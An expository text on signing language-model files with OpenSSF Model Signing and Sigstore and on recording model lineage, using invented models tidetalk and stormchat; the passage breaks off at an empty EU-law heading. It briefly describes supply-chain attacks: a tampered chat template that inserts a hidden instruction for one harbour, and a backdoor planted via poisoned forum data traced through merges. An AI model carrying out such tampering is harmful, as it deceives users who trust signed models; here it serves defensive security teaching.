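A valid signature ties an identity to particular bytes, so a producer must decide which bytes make up a model version before signing it. For a Python library, those bytes are usually a single package file. A language model is more often a folder of ten or twenty files, and its name doesn't determine what the folder contains.

### What identifies a version

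Anyone can upload a model under a familiar name. Mihai Maruseac, who leads the AI working group at the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), points out in its podcast episode *Signing the Future* (2026) that several accounts on the model-sharing site Hugging Face offer versions of Meta's Llama models. One account is Meta's, but others, he says, belong to security researchers who uploaded malicious models to show that users shouldn't rely on a model's name.

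Adding the account name helps, but it still identifies a repository, not a version. The owner can replace the weights, correct the configuration or edit the chat template without changing the repository's address. Loading software normally takes the newest state of the main branch, so the files a user gets depend on when they download them. The signing instructions in both Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) and Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025) have the reader fetch a model from Hugging Face without naming a commit. Two people who follow the steps a month apart could therefore sign different files under the same name.

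A commit identifier solves most of this. Model repositories on Hugging Face use Git, and its loading functions accept a commit identifier through a parameter called `revision`. They also accept a tag, which is weaker because tags can move. Weight files are too big for ordinary Git, so repositories commonly use Git LFS, an extension that stores each large file elsewhere and leaves a short pointer containing the file's SHA-256 digest. The commit identifier covers the pointer and, through it, the weights. The user may still be trusting the site, because a program that downloads files over the web by commit identifier doesn't necessarily recompute the identifier from what it receives.

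One commit may also leave out parts of the model. A configuration file can refer to custom code in a second repository, and an adapter often identifies its base model only by name. The second repository and the base model each need their own commit identifier. When a repository holds the same weights in several formats, the version record should list the files that the system loads.

Ana, who maintains the invented tidebook library, also publishes tidetalk, an equally invented language model that answers questions about tides. Version 1.2 consists of eight files:

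| File | Digest | What it affects |
|---|---|---|
| `model-00001-of-00002.safetensors` | 41d0… | the first half of the weights |
| `model-00002-of-00002.safetensors` | b7e2… | the second half of the weights |
| `model.safetensors.index.json` | 0c95… | which file the software opens for each weight |
| `config.json` | e83b… | the number, type and size of the layers |
| `generation_config.json` | 5a17… | the default settings for choosing the next word |
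| `tokenizer.json` | c19a… | how the software splits text into the units the model processes |
| `chat_template.jinja` | 72f4… | how the software lays out a conversation for the model |
| `README.md` | d60e… | nothing while the model runs |

Changing any of the first seven can alter the model's answers or stop it from loading. The first two columns are essentially the manifest that Ana will sign.

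### From a folder to a signature

OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) is a format for signing all of a model's files together. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, present it as suitable for models of any type and size. The software that implements it doesn't need to understand a weight file, because it treats the model as a folder of bytes. It works in five steps:

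1. It computes the digest of every file in the folder. According to Sigstore's *model_signing.hashing*, the default is SHA-256, and the signer can choose BLAKE2 or BLAKE3, two other hash functions. The software skips Git's own files, such as `.gitattributes`, and any paths that the signer excludes.
2. It lists each path with its digest, which gives the manifest. It writes this list in a canonical form, with a fixed order and layout, so that the same files always produce the same manifest.
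3. It places the manifest in an in-toto statement, the format that also held tidebook's provenance. The predicate type marks the statement as a model signature and not, say, a build record.
4. It signs the statement and puts the statement and signature into an envelope.
5. It adds the material needed to check the signature, such as a certificate, and saves everything in one file, by default `model.sig`.

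The signature is stored outside the model's own files. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), explains that storing it inside them would require changes to every model format, and new formats keep appearing. CoSAI, an industry group that recommends OMS, also suggests computing a root digest from the manifest so that other documents could refer to the whole model by a single value.

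The envelope in step 4 follows a format called DSSE (Dead Simple Signing Envelope). Let p be the payload, which here is the statement, and t a short string naming the payload's type. The signer does not sign p alone. With |x| for the length of x and ‖ for joining, the signature covers

"DSSEv1" ‖ |t| ‖ t ‖ |p| ‖ p,

with spaces between the parts. Since the type is under the signature, nobody can take a signature made for one kind of document and pass it off as a signature on another kind.

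Anyone writing their own verification software should decode a real signature file first, because descriptions of the statement's layout disagree. Sigstore's README for version 1.1.1 puts the pairs of paths and digests in the `subject` field. Sigstore's *model_signing*, which documents the same version, describes a custom predicate that identifies all the model's components. A personal tutorial by hsiangjenli, *[tutorial] Introduction to sigstore's model signing tool* describes a verifier that compares a `resources` list in the predicate, recomputes digests according to `serialization` information, and checks one digest for the whole model. The predicate layout fits better with the library's ability to detect the hashing settings from the signature. The statement is stored in `model.sig` as Base64 text, and Red Hat gives a one-line command to decode it.

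### Whose signature to expect

OMS lets signers choose which kind of key to use. Their choice affects what they must protect and what the verifier must know beforehand.

| Method | What the signer keeps | What the verifier needs beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Keyless, through Sigstore | no signing key | the expected account or workflow, and its identity provider |
| Certificate | a private key and certificate | a root certificate that the verifier trusts |
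| Bare key | a private key | the matching public key |
| Hardware device | the device that holds the private key | the public key, copied from the device |

Sigstore's tools default to the keyless method, which Maruseac also recommends. He told OpenSSF that the other methods exist for organizations that don't have Sigstore yet, or that already sign software in another way and don't want to change two things at once. A company that doesn't want its signing events in a public log can run its own Sigstore servers.

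A rogue insider with access to the signing workflow can release models as if the company had signed them, and recording signatures in the log only helps the company notice afterwards. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, which announced version 1.0 of the software, slightly overstates the log's benefits by suggesting that it prevents such releases.

To verify tidetalk, a user runs a command of this form:

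`model_signing verify tidetalk-1.2 --signature model.sig --identity "$WHO" --identity_provider "$WHERE"`

The last two values have no default because the software cannot determine whom the user means to trust. Sigstore notes that signing and hashing can run on default settings but verification cannot. If Ana signed through her GitHub account, a check that names Google as the provider fails even if she uses the same email address for both. If an automated workflow on GitHub signed the model, the identity includes the repository, the workflow file and the branch. The user should compare the whole identity, because the attacker in the second LiteLLM compromise relied on a repository name that differed by one hyphen.

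IBM publishes a complete command of this kind for its Granite models. IBM's *Signature verification* gives an IBM email address as the expected signer and specifies IBM's own identity provider. The page is slightly inconsistent, giving the address in lower case in the text but with capitals in the command, and introducing version 1.0.1 of the software just above a line that installs 1.1.1. Users should take the address from the producer's own website or documentation rather than from a file next to the model, for the same reason as with digests.

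### What happens when a file changes

Verification checks the signature on the statement and the identity behind it, then hashes the folder again and compares the new manifest with the signed one. The model passes only if everything matches. Here are some things that could happen to tidetalk 1.2 between Ana's computer and the user's:

| Event | Signature on the manifest | Signer | Files |
|---|---|---|---|
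| Nothing | valid | as expected | match |
| Someone edits `chat_template.jinja` | valid | as expected | one digest differs |
| Someone deletes `config.json` | valid | as expected | one file missing |
| Someone adds `modeling_tidetalk.py` | valid | as expected | one file too many |
| Someone edits the template and its entry in the manifest | invalid | not established | not compared |
| Someone edits the template and signs a new manifest | valid | someone else | match |
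| Someone substitutes all of version 1.1, with its signature | valid | as expected | match |

Red Hat tried the deletion on a 2-billion-parameter IBM Granite model. After signing the model and verifying it successfully, Red Hat removed `config.json` and ran the verification command again, which failed with the message "Signature mismatch". The message is confusing because the manifest's signature was still valid, but the folder no longer matched the manifest.

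An added file matters because some models come with Python code that the loading software runs. A check that only looked on disk for each file in the signed list would miss an added file. The OMS software detects added files because it compares two complete manifests.

The same strictness causes false alarms. IBM tells users to fetch the weight files through Git LFS before verifying, because otherwise the folder contains only the pointers, whose digests are different. The check also fails if a user saves notes or temporary files in the folder. Symbolic links, which point to files stored elsewhere, stop the software with an error unless the user allows them. Users will run into this error with download tools that keep one copy of each file and link to it from several folders.

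A signer can avoid some false alarms by excluding files from the signature. Excluding the README, Sigstore's example, seems harmless. However, an attacker can change any excluded file without invalidating the signature, so the list of exclusions should be short and a verifier should review it.

The last row of the table is the most worrying because all the checks pass. Ana did sign version 1.1, but if it had a flaw that she fixed in 1.2, an attacker who controls the download site could keep serving 1.1 to people who ask for 1.2. The signature ties Ana to a set of files but doesn't identify the release. In 2025, Maruseac and colleagues listed the model version among the metadata that the project still hoped to include. Until it is included, a user can record the expected root digest of each release along with the signer. Ana could also put a file with the version number in the folder. The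 manifest would cover that file like any other, but it helps only if the user's software compares the number with the version requested.

### Signing only part of a model

If a producer signs only the weights, which are the largest and most expensive part of a model, the other files remain unsigned. Most of those are short text files that an attacker can edit in seconds.

The chat template, for example, is a small program, with conditions and loops, that turns a list of messages into the text the model reads. If the signature covered tidetalk's weights but not its template, an attacker could add a condition so that, whenever a user mentions a certain harbour, the template inserts an instruction to report high tide an hour late. The weights' signature would still be valid because the weights haven't changed, and tests that never mention that harbour would show nothing unusual. If the signature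 covered the whole folder, the altered template would fail the check.

Signing every file separately does not solve the problem either. An attacker could combine the weights of tidetalk 1.2 with the tokenizer of 1.1, and every file would have a valid signature from Ana even though she never released that combination. If the two versions number their tokens differently, the model would receive the wrong words. CoSAI also objects that users would have to collect many signatures and run many checks, and would presumably skip some.

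Red Hat also argues against the opposite approach, signing the whole model as one big file, but some of its objections are weak. It claims that checking such a signature means loading the entire model into memory, but hash functions read a file piece by piece, and Sigstore's library reads 1 MB at a time by default. It also objects that a small edit makes the producer sign everything again. That is true of OMS as well, since any change to a file changes the manifest. But computing the new signature takes very little time, and a producer who has kept the digests of the other files needs to hash only the one that changed.

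The better argument for a manifest is that it lets a user check part of a model. If a repository offers the same weights in two formats, someone who uses one of them shouldn't have to download both to verify it. CoSAI recommends a separate digest for each file partly for this reason, and the library can restrict hashing to a chosen set of files. That set must include every file the loading software will open, or the user could again load an unchecked template.

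Some formats, such as GGUF, which is common for running models on personal computers, reduce the risk by packing the weights, tokenizer and template into one file. But most software for running models lets the operator supply a different template at startup, and no signature on the model covers that template.

### How long hashing takes

Signing a manifest takes a fraction of a second regardless of the model's size, but hashing the files takes much longer. Sigstore expects hashing to be the slowest part of both signing and verification, with a running time proportional to the model's size on disk.

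A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at 16 bits each, is 140 GB. If one processor core can hash 0.5 GB per second, a round figure for illustration, it would need 280 seconds, or nearly five minutes, to hash the whole model. Red Hat mentions that Hugging Face recommends splitting weights into files of about 20 GB, which here gives seven files. Seven cores could hash one file each and finish in 40 seconds, but an eighth core would be unused.

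The library can therefore divide files into shards, 1 GB each by default, and list a digest for each shard. With 140 shards and 16 cores, the work takes nine rounds of two seconds each, or 18 seconds. The manifest gets longer because it has an entry for every shard, and a user can't compare those entries directly with the whole-file digests that a download page might show.

BLAKE3 makes sharding unnecessary because it already lets many cores hash one file in parallel. If a signer chooses both, the library ignores the sharding request.

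These figures assume that the disk can keep up. Sixteen cores that each process 0.5 GB per second need a disk that delivers 8 GB per second. A disk that delivers 2 GB per second takes 70 seconds to supply 140 GB, however many cores are used. Sigstore suggests that a single worker may be faster than many on a spinning hard disk, which is slow at reading from several places at once.

For most purposes, a minute or so of checking is acceptable, since downloading 140 GB usually takes far longer. The delay matters more for a service that starts new copies of a model whenever demand rises and has to check each one first. Sigstore's developers have considered computing digests for individual tensors, the blocks of numbers that make up the weights, and Red Hat mentions moving the hashing to a GPU. Their documentation describes both as future possibilities.

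### When to sign and when to check

A signature protects files only after they are signed. Maruseac told OpenSSF about interns who sabotaged other interns' training jobs by tampering with a checkpoint from which training then resumed. A signature on the finished model would have been valid despite the damaged weights. CoSAI advises producers to sign as early as possible, ideally when the training job writes the files, and to sign again at publication. NVIDIA signs its models just before publishing them in NGC, its online catalogue, so that signature alone gives users no evidence of what happened to the files between training and release.

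Users should check a model before they load it. This is critical for pickle files, a Python format that many older models use, because loading one can run code hidden inside it. Checking the model's behaviour after loading may therefore be too late. The safetensors format avoids this danger because it holds only numbers and descriptive text. CoSAI gives a ban on pickle files as an example of a rule that an organization might enforce alongside signatures, since a signed pickle file can still run any code its producer put in it.

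CoSAI recommends verifying a model after download and again immediately before loading it, because anyone with write access to the disk could change a verified file in between. To avoid hashing everything twice, Maruseac describes verifying the model once and then moving it to storage that nobody can modify. He also hopes that frameworks such as PyTorch and JAX will eventually check signatures themselves and refuse to load a model that fails. That would protect users who never run the verification command, although somebody would still have to specify which signers the framework should accept.

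In the scheme Maruseac describes, the hub also verifies a model's signature when the producer uploads it, and shows a badge on the model's page. Users who trust the hub can rely on the badge, and others can run the check themselves. CoSAI's claim that signing "completely eliminates" the risk of a malicious or compromised distributor altering a model holds only for users who check the signature themselves, against an identity they learned somewhere other than the hub. A compromised hub could show the badge next to altered files. It could also delete the signature and present the model as unsigned, which would deceive any user who accepts unsigned models.

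### Which publishers sign their models

NVIDIA was the first large publisher to use OMS. CoSAI reports that every NVIDIA model published in NGC since March 2025 has come with an OMS signature. NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification* explains that NIM, the company's packaged software for running models, automatically compares checksums of the files it downloads, but users have to check the signature separately.

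Kaggle, a Google-owned site that hosts models and datasets, has built signing into uploads. According to Maruseac, Kaggle's upload library generates a signature, and its servers then verify it. Most uploaders would never sign by hand, so automatic signing is probably the more promising approach for ordinary users. A signature made at upload shows that nobody has changed the files since then, but not where the uploader got them.

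Elsewhere the tools are less settled. IBM calls signing for its Granite models experimental and warns that changes could break existing checks. PyPI (2026) lists a Red Hat package of the signing software, updated in April 2026, as a technology preview. The original package's maintainers still classify version 1.1.1 as alpha software, even though they promise a stable interface in the documentation.

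Nasjonalbiblioteket's *Verify* describes the Norwegian national library's own method for checking its models. The user unpacks a small archive into the model's folder and runs a script that compares the files with a list of SHA-256 digests. A Greek certificate authority certifies the library's identity, which makes the method much like OMS with a certificate. The user should check the certificate before running the script, because an attacker's script would report that everything was fine.

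These examples show that signing can fit into a publisher's release process, but not what share of published models are signed. When OpenSSF asked Maruseac in July 2026 where the project needed help, he named adoption by hubs, frameworks and other tools. One of his examples was Ollama, which downloads a model in the background the first time a user runs it. Its users may never see the model's files or verify them.

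The format is also still changing. Some early adopters used one of several test formats before version 1.0 came out, and their signatures were incompatible with it. Version 1.1 added signing with hardware devices. A planned version 2 would let a single file hold several attestations about a model, such as a test score or a record that somebody quantized it from another model. Each attestation currently needs its own file, so a model with a long history could have a few weight files and dozens of attestation files.

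The working group first proposed a text file with one signed attestation per line. Maruseac acknowledges that somebody could delete a line. If that line recorded a failed safety test, the remaining signatures would still be valid and the model would look better than it was. A signed list of the lines would expose the deletion, but nobody could add an attestation later without going back to its signer. The group had not settled the question by July.

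### What a valid signature leaves open

A model may be harmful even if the user has the right version of its files from the right signer. CoSAI says that a signature doesn't guarantee performance, fairness or robustness. A backdoor introduced during training is signed along with the rest of the model. A signature also doesn't help if an attacker has taken over the signing process, as in the second LiteLLM compromise.

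A signature also doesn't show who made the model. Maruseac mentions people who download somebody else's model and upload it again in their own name, and they can sign it too. CoSAI argues that if a producer signs all its models, nobody else can pass off a model as that producer's. This works if users know that the producer signs everything and treat an unsigned model as suspicious. It doesn't stop another company from claiming the producer's model as its own, and both parties can then show valid signatures on identical weights. If both used a transparency log, the entry dates show who signed first. That is some evidence of who made the model but not proof, because the original producer may have published for months before starting to sign.

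Withdrawing a model is also difficult. A Sigstore certificate expires within minutes, but Sigstore says users can verify signatures made with it at any later time. Otherwise, every model would become unverifiable shortly after release. But when Ana discovers a serious flaw in tidetalk 1.2, her signature on it also stays valid. She can announce the problem and publish the digests of the affected files, but a user whose software checks only the signature won't find out.

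CoSAI treats a signature as support for a claim by an identified party. Users decide whom to believe, and if they find that a producer made a false claim, they trust that producer less. This view of signatures is realistic, although it does little to protect the first users who are deceived. CoSAI is less convincing when it says that signing makes producers "immune to claims of negligence or liability", because if a signed model causes harm, the signature is good evidence that the producer released exactly that model.

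## Recording where a model came from

A user can tell from a valid signature on tidetalk who released the files and that nobody has altered them since, but not which model Ana started from or what data she used. Nobody can work those out from the weights afterwards, so they have to come from records she kept while doing the work.

CoSAI distinguishes three kinds of signed claim. An integrity claim gives a model's digest, a provenance claim describes the process and inputs that produced it, and a property claim covers anything else, such as a test score. A model's lineage is a series of provenance claims in which the output of one step is an input to a later step.

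### What to record at each step

Training, merging, quantizing and changing the file format are separate steps, and each needs its own record. Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026), in *Attesting LLM Pipelines*, list what a training record should contain, and most of their list applies to the other steps too. With a few additions, it comes to this:

- Inputs: the digest of every model, dataset and adapter that went in, and the role each one played. A dataset also needs its sampling rules, since two runs can draw different examples from the same files.
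- Code: the commit of each script and the version of each tool.
- Settings: the learning rate, batch size, random seeds and anything else the operator chose.
- Environment: the container image, libraries, drivers and type of chip.
- Operator: the person or automated workflow that ran the step, and whose machines it ran on.
- Outputs: the digest of everything the step produced, including its log.
- Release decision: who approved the output for release, and on the strength of which tests.

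The decision to release a model belongs in a signed record separate from its lineage, because it comes later and often from a different person. Without a release record, users might mistake an abandoned checkpoint that leaked from Ana's server for a release, since its lineage would be complete and accurate. The release record that Tan and colleagues propose also covers the file format, any custom code, the results of malware scans, and the permissions the model needs, such as network access.

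Digests are less reliable for datasets than for models, because some datasets consist of links. LAION-5B is a list of web addresses with captions, so its digest stays the same when somebody replaces a picture at one of those addresses. The record should therefore include a digest of what the trainer downloaded. Cesarano and Monperrus point out that outside suppliers can also change their data without announcing a new version. To trace a dataset further back, a collector has to note when each source arrived and in what state.

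### A merge with three parents

Ana's next model, tidetalk 2.0, has a more complicated history than version 1.2. (The other models here are invented too.) She starts from coastline-7b, a base model published by another laboratory, and trains an adapter for it on questions about tides. Ben, a developer she has never met, has fine-tuned the same base model on posts from a sailing forum and released the result as stormchat 1.0. Ana merges the two so that tidetalk can also discuss storms. She then quantizes the merged model to four bits per weight so that it fits on a phone.

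Let W be the weights of coastline-7b, Δ_A the change that the adapter makes to them, and Δ_S the change that Ben's fine-tuning made. If Ana gives the tide model a weight of 0.6 and stormchat a weight of 0.4, the merged weights are

0.6 (W + Δ_A) + 0.4 (W + Δ_S) = W + 0.6 Δ_A + 0.4 Δ_S.

The result contains the whole base model, 60% of the adapter's change and 40% of Ben's. It has three parents because the adapter and the base model are separate artifacts, each with its own digest. The record for the merge could look like this:

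| Field | Value for tidetalk 2.0 |
|---|---|
| Step | weighted average of two models |
| Input: base model | coastline-7b, digest 3b90… |
| Input: adapter | tide adapter, digest a4c2…; added to the base model first; weight of the sum 0.6 |
| Input: fine-tuned model | stormchat 1.0, digest 58ef…; weight 0.4 |
| Earlier records | the digest of each input's own lineage record |
| Tokenizer and chat template | copied from coastline-7b |
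| Code | merge tool, commit 91fa… |
| Settings | configuration file, digest 2d6c…; 32-bit arithmetic, 16-bit output |
| Environment | container image, digest c803…; processor type |
| Operator | the merge workflow in Ana's repository |
| Output | manifest of tidetalk 2.0, root digest e17d… |

Each proportion is recorded next to a digest, so the software can list the parents in any order. The digests of the earlier records also reveal later changes to the history. If Ben later deleted a dataset from stormchat's record, that record's digest would no longer match the one in Ana's record.

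Ben may never have written a record. CoSAI expects this to be common and says organizations that chain signatures need a fallback for ancestors without attestations. Ana could enter "no record" for stormchat and still list its digest, so readers can see where the known history stops.

The quantized model gets its own record, with e17d… as an input. A colleague who approves the release signs another record that lists the digest of the quantized files and the tests they passed.

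### Following a contaminated dataset forward

Suppose Ben discovers that somebody planted posts in version 3 of his sailing-forum dataset to give models a backdoor. To find the affected models, an investigator searches for every record that lists that version's digest as an input. The investigator marks the outputs in those records as possibly affected, then searches for their digests in the same way, repeating the process until it finds nothing new.

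| Artifact | Inputs in its record | Affected? |
|---|---|---|
| coastline-7b | a web corpus | no |
| tide adapter | coastline-7b, tide questions | no |
| stormchat 1.0 | coastline-7b, sailing-forum dataset 3 | yes |
| stormchat 1.1 | coastline-7b, sailing-forum dataset 4 | no, if version 4 lacks the planted posts |
| tidetalk 2.0 | coastline-7b, tide adapter, stormchat 1.0 | yes |
| tidetalk 2.0, 4-bit | tidetalk 2.0 | yes |
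| tidetalk mini | coastline-1b, answers written by tidetalk 2.0 | yes |

Tidetalk mini is easy to miss because it was trained on text that tidetalk 2.0 generated, and the search finds that connection only if the dataset of generated text has a record too. If version 2 of the forum data contains the same posts, the investigator should also search for it, since it has a different digest.

"Affected" means only that the bad data could have influenced the model. Forty per cent of Ben's change may or may not be enough for the backdoor to work in tidetalk 2.0. Ana can test for the backdoor, but repeating the merge with stormchat 1.1 and quantizing the result again is safer. Her record has the proportions and settings she needs to do this.

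In practice the search is harder, because lineage records point backwards, from a model to its inputs. Someone who has tidetalk 2.0 can follow its record to stormchat and from there to the dataset. Ben has to search in the other direction, and tidetalk isn't in his records because Ana made it later without telling him. He would need an index of other people's records that he could search by input digest. A public log could provide one for published records. For private models, the best he can do is announce the digests of the bad dataset and of stormchat 1.0, and hope that the models' owners see the announcement and search their own records.

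The LAION-5B case shows the problem with having no such records. Only developers who already knew that their model depended on the dataset could follow the Stanford Internet Observatory's advice to deprecate such models. Someone who had merged three image generators from a hosting site may well not have known. LAION later published a cleaned version of the dataset, which helped people training new models but did not change existing ones.

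### How much lineage is public

Most public records of a model's lineage are a few lines in its model card, the page that describes the model on a hosting site. Hugging Face has metadata fields for a model's licence, base model and training datasets. *Hidden Licensing Risks in the LLMware Ecosystem* (2026) gives the example of Llama-3.1-SuperNova-Lite, whose card declares all three. The paper calls the site's dependency information comprehensive.

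Many people leave the fields that record a model's origin empty or fill them in badly. Stalnaker's *An Analysis of the Machine Learning Supply Chain on Hugging Face* collected the metadata of 760,460 models in July 2024 and tried to connect them. It could not match 2,501 declarations of a base model, or 34,159 declarations of a dataset, to anything public on the site. Some of the models and datasets had probably been deleted or renamed, some names were typing errors, and a few seemed to be usernames.

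Much of the trouble came from how owners named parent models. Hugging Face gives every model a permanent identifier, but Stalnaker found no owner who used one to refer to a parent. In 16,477 cases, the owner gave only the model's name, without the account it belonged to. Someone who wrote "roberta-base" probably meant the well-known model from Facebook, though 39 other models had the same name. More than 5,600 models shared the name "ppo-LunarLander-v2". The records also listed 675 models as their own parents.

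Stalnaker convincingly explains why such errors survive. If a software project lists the wrong dependency, the program usually fails to install or run, and somebody fixes the list. But a model works just as well with a wrong entry on its card. This suggests that better forms and reminders will achieve less than software that depends on the entry being right, such as a loader that uses the recorded digest to fetch the base model.

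In the lineages he could reconstruct, Stalnaker counted 53,151 paths from a base model to a model with no descendants, with an average of 6.2 models on each. Merges raise that average, because a model with two parents lies on at least two paths. The longest path had 40 models, 39 of them from one owner and named "command-r-39-layer" down to "command-r-1-layer". Judging by the names, each of these probably just removes a layer from the one before, though Stalnaker suggests they may be successive improvements. In 82.9% of the paths, the owner of the last model owned none of the others, so tracing that model means relying on other owners' records.

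In 2024, Hugging Face's metadata had no standard way to record whether a child model was a fine-tuned or a quantized version of its parent. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) describes newer tags that record this relationship, such as `base_model:finetune:` followed by the parent's name.

Public metadata still don't link many models to their training data. Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, started with the 1,922,385 models on Hugging Face on 8 August 2025 and kept those with at least one "like", together with their ancestors. They could link only 39,942 of these 152,246 models (26%) to an identifiable dataset, either directly or through an ancestor.

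Information also gets lost as it passes from datasets to models to applications. Jewitt and colleagues found that only 27.59% of models trained on datasets with a full licence text and copyright notice had kept the notice. Of applications built on properly documented models, 5.75% had kept the model's notice.

### Which format to use

Several formats can hold more than a model card does, but they come from different fields and leave out different things.

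| Format | Identifies a parent by | Several parents | Share of each parent in a merge | Signed | Version and status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model card | name | yes | no | no | optional metadata on Hugging Face |
| CycloneDX | name; digest optional | yes | custom field | optional | 1.6 (2024) and 1.7 (2025) support models |
| SPDX | name; digest optional | yes | custom field | separately | AI and dataset profiles since 3.0 (2024) |
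| in-toto with SLSA provenance | digest, address or both | yes | custom field | yes | SLSA 1.2 |
| C2PA | digest and address | yes | custom field | yes | guidance for version 2.3 |
| IETF individual draft | digest | no | no | yes | expired 2 October 2026 |

CycloneDX and SPDX are the two main formats for software bills of materials, and both now support AI bills of materials (AIBOMs), which list models and datasets alongside software. An SPDX file can record, for example, that a model was trained on a certain dataset or descends from another model. An AIBOM is also the natural place to list licences and known vulnerabilities. The formats require so little, however, that a file can be valid without naming any dataset. Stalnaker tested whether model cards could serve as AIBOMs and concluded that they leave out too much, which is a reason to doubt AIBOMs that software generates from them. The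 international standard for SPDX, ISO/IEC 5962, dates from 2021, before SPDX had an AI profile.

An in-toto attestation suits the individual steps better, because one signature covers the digests of both inputs and outputs. It can record Ana's three parents and their proportions, although she would have to make up the field names for the latter. Tan and colleagues combine the two approaches, using in-toto attestations for claims about training and a CycloneDX file for claims about the release. This is probably the best choice for most producers at present, since both formats have working tools.

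The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) developed its format to show where photographs and videos came from. A signed manifest lists a file's "ingredients". C2PA's *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* applies the format to models, listing the base model and the fine-tuning dataset as the ingredients of a fine-tuned model. Producers can also treat each intermediate checkpoint as a separate asset, with the previous checkpoint and the training data as its ingredients, so that users can trace two releases to the point where they diverged.

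C2PA is less suited to adapters. It allows a producer to present an adapter as a fine-tuned model, but readers then have to know that it can't run without its base. The producer can also present the adapter and its base as an ensemble, meaning several models that produce an output together, but C2PA has no guidance yet on how to represent ensembles. It doesn't cover merges. Ana could list her merged model's three parents as ingredients, though the proportions would again need a custom field. One entry in C2PA's sample manifest uses SHA-1, so she should take care when copying it.

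*Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a chain of signed records for the training data, the weights, any quantization, the deployment and each answer. Each record contains the digest of the one before it. The chain is simple to check, but it can't describe a merge because each record has only one predecessor. Even Ana's adapter would be a problem, because the record for weights has a field for the training data but none for a parent model.

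The document is an Internet-Draft, which anyone may submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), so it doesn't have the IETF's endorsement. It expired on 2 October 2026, apparently without a successor. Sharif's signatures on answers and per-layer error figures for quantized models may still be useful to whoever designs the next format.

### Collecting the records automatically

People forget to write records, and some have reasons to write false ones. Atlas, a framework from Intel Labs, tries to address both problems by having the training system produce the records. *Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) sets seven requirements. Verifiers must be able to detect tampering with any artifact and check the lineage as a whole, and every transformation must leave an authenticated record. The system must also isolate the training machines, let producers control who sees their data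 and models, work with any pipeline, and add little overhead.

Atlas meets them as follows:

1. A small program, the attestation client, runs beside the pipeline. It hashes each input and asks a verification service to check it.
2. The pipeline runs inside a trusted execution environment, so that the company that owns the machines can't easily interfere with it or read the data.
3. When the step ends, the client writes a record with the digests of the inputs and outputs, the settings, and the hardware's statement of which software ran. It includes the digest of each input's own record and signs the whole with a key generated inside the environment.
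4. The client sends the record to a transparency log.
5. A verifier later checks the signers and digests, then the hardware statements, and then the chain of earlier records as far back as its policy requires.

The prototype uses Kubeflow, a common system for running machine-learning pipelines, and Intel's TDX hardware. It writes its records as C2PA manifests and stores them in an extended version of Rekor, Sigstore's log. Spoczynski and colleagues tested it on two jobs. One fine-tuned BERT, an older language model, and the other fine-tuned a BGE reranker, which sorts search results, on two base models. Training took less than 8% longer in every test. Verification time grew in proportion to model size, and caching cut it by up to half.

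These figures are encouraging but preliminary, as Spoczynski and colleagues say. The results don't include absolute times, and both jobs were tiny compared with training a large language model. The system did not yet support training across many machines, and hardware attestation for GPUs was incomplete, although GPUs do nearly all the computation in large training runs. The security analysis is based on the design and doesn't include any attempted attacks. The prototype also runs the verifier in the same container as the client, which is convenient for a demonstration but fits poorly with a design that treats the machines' owner as a possible attacker.

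Atlas is also supposed to expose producers who hide a dependency. This works for files that enter the pipeline under their own digests, but a producer could mix a forbidden dataset into a permitted one beforehand and feed in the combined file. The record would show the correct digest of a file whose origin nobody has attested.

### Refusing models without records

Records help only if somebody checks them, and Tan and colleagues propose a gate that does so before a model enters an organization's training or production systems. The gate verifies signatures and provenance where they exist, bans unsafe file formats, and scans the files for malicious code. It then allows, blocks, or quarantines the model and records the reason.

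In one example, a team downloads a checkpoint with no named signer, in a format that can run code when loaded. The gate quarantines the checkpoint and lists possible fixes, such as converting the file to a safe format or supplying provenance. If the organization has a sandbox, it can load the model there, and the gate would block the model if it made an unexpected network connection.

Tan and colleagues had not yet evaluated the gate when they wrote their position paper. They plan to test it on a compromised software package, on malious models collected from Hugging Face and on models with backdoors. Their main measure, coverage, is the share of steps in an attack at which at least one rule fires. A gate that quarantined everything would score 100%, so the planned count of false alarms on harmless models will matter just as much. A gate that required the training data to be known would also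 quarantine about three quarters of the models that Jewitt and colleagues examined.

### Trade secrets

Companies object that a full lineage record would show competitors which datasets a producer chose, in what proportions, and with which settings. Some of the data may also be personal or under a confidentiality agreement. The objection is serious, because producers often spend a great deal of money finding out which mixture works. But a record can be useful without being public. A producer can sign it, publish only its digest, and show the contents to an auditor, who can confirm that nobody has changed them since the digest was published.

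A producer can also commit to each field separately, just as it can commit to the original of an obfuscated model, and reveal one field at a time. Tan and colleagues suggest storing hashes of settings and seeds but don't mention adding the long random numbers that such commitments need. Without those numbers, the hashes would hide very little. A competitor who considers 50 learning rates, 20 batch sizes, 5 optimizers and 10,000 seeds has 50 million combinations to try, and an ordinary computer can hash them all in about a minute to find the one that matches.

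For training data, Sharif proposes a Merkle tree over the digests of all documents. The producer signs the root and can later prove that a particular document was in the corpus without showing the rest. His example corpus has 15 million documents, so a proof takes 24 digests, or 768 bytes. The tree cannot prove that a document is absent, so an author could not use it to confirm that a book was left out. If the documents were sorted by digest, the producer could prove absence by showing the two adjacent digests between which the book's digest would fall. That proof would still not rule out a copy of the book that differed by one character.

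More advanced methods could let a producer show facts about a record without revealing the record itself. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) describes zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove knowledge of a secret without disclosing it, and confidential computing, in which trusted hardware conceals the data and program and reveals only selected results. A producer could in principle use either to show that none of its hidden inputs is on a list of banned datasets. Buyers should ask what a product actually hides, because people often use "zero-knowledge" for proofs that are merely short, as Allen and colleagues note.

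Selective disclosure therefore resolves most of the objection when an auditor wants to trace back from a known model. It helps much less with tracing forward. If Ana commits to her inputs without revealing them, Ben can't find out that tidetalk contains stormchat, so Ana has to do the searching. A commitment also binds a producer only to what they claimed at the time, so a dataset that Ana left out of the record stays hidden.

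### What EU law requires

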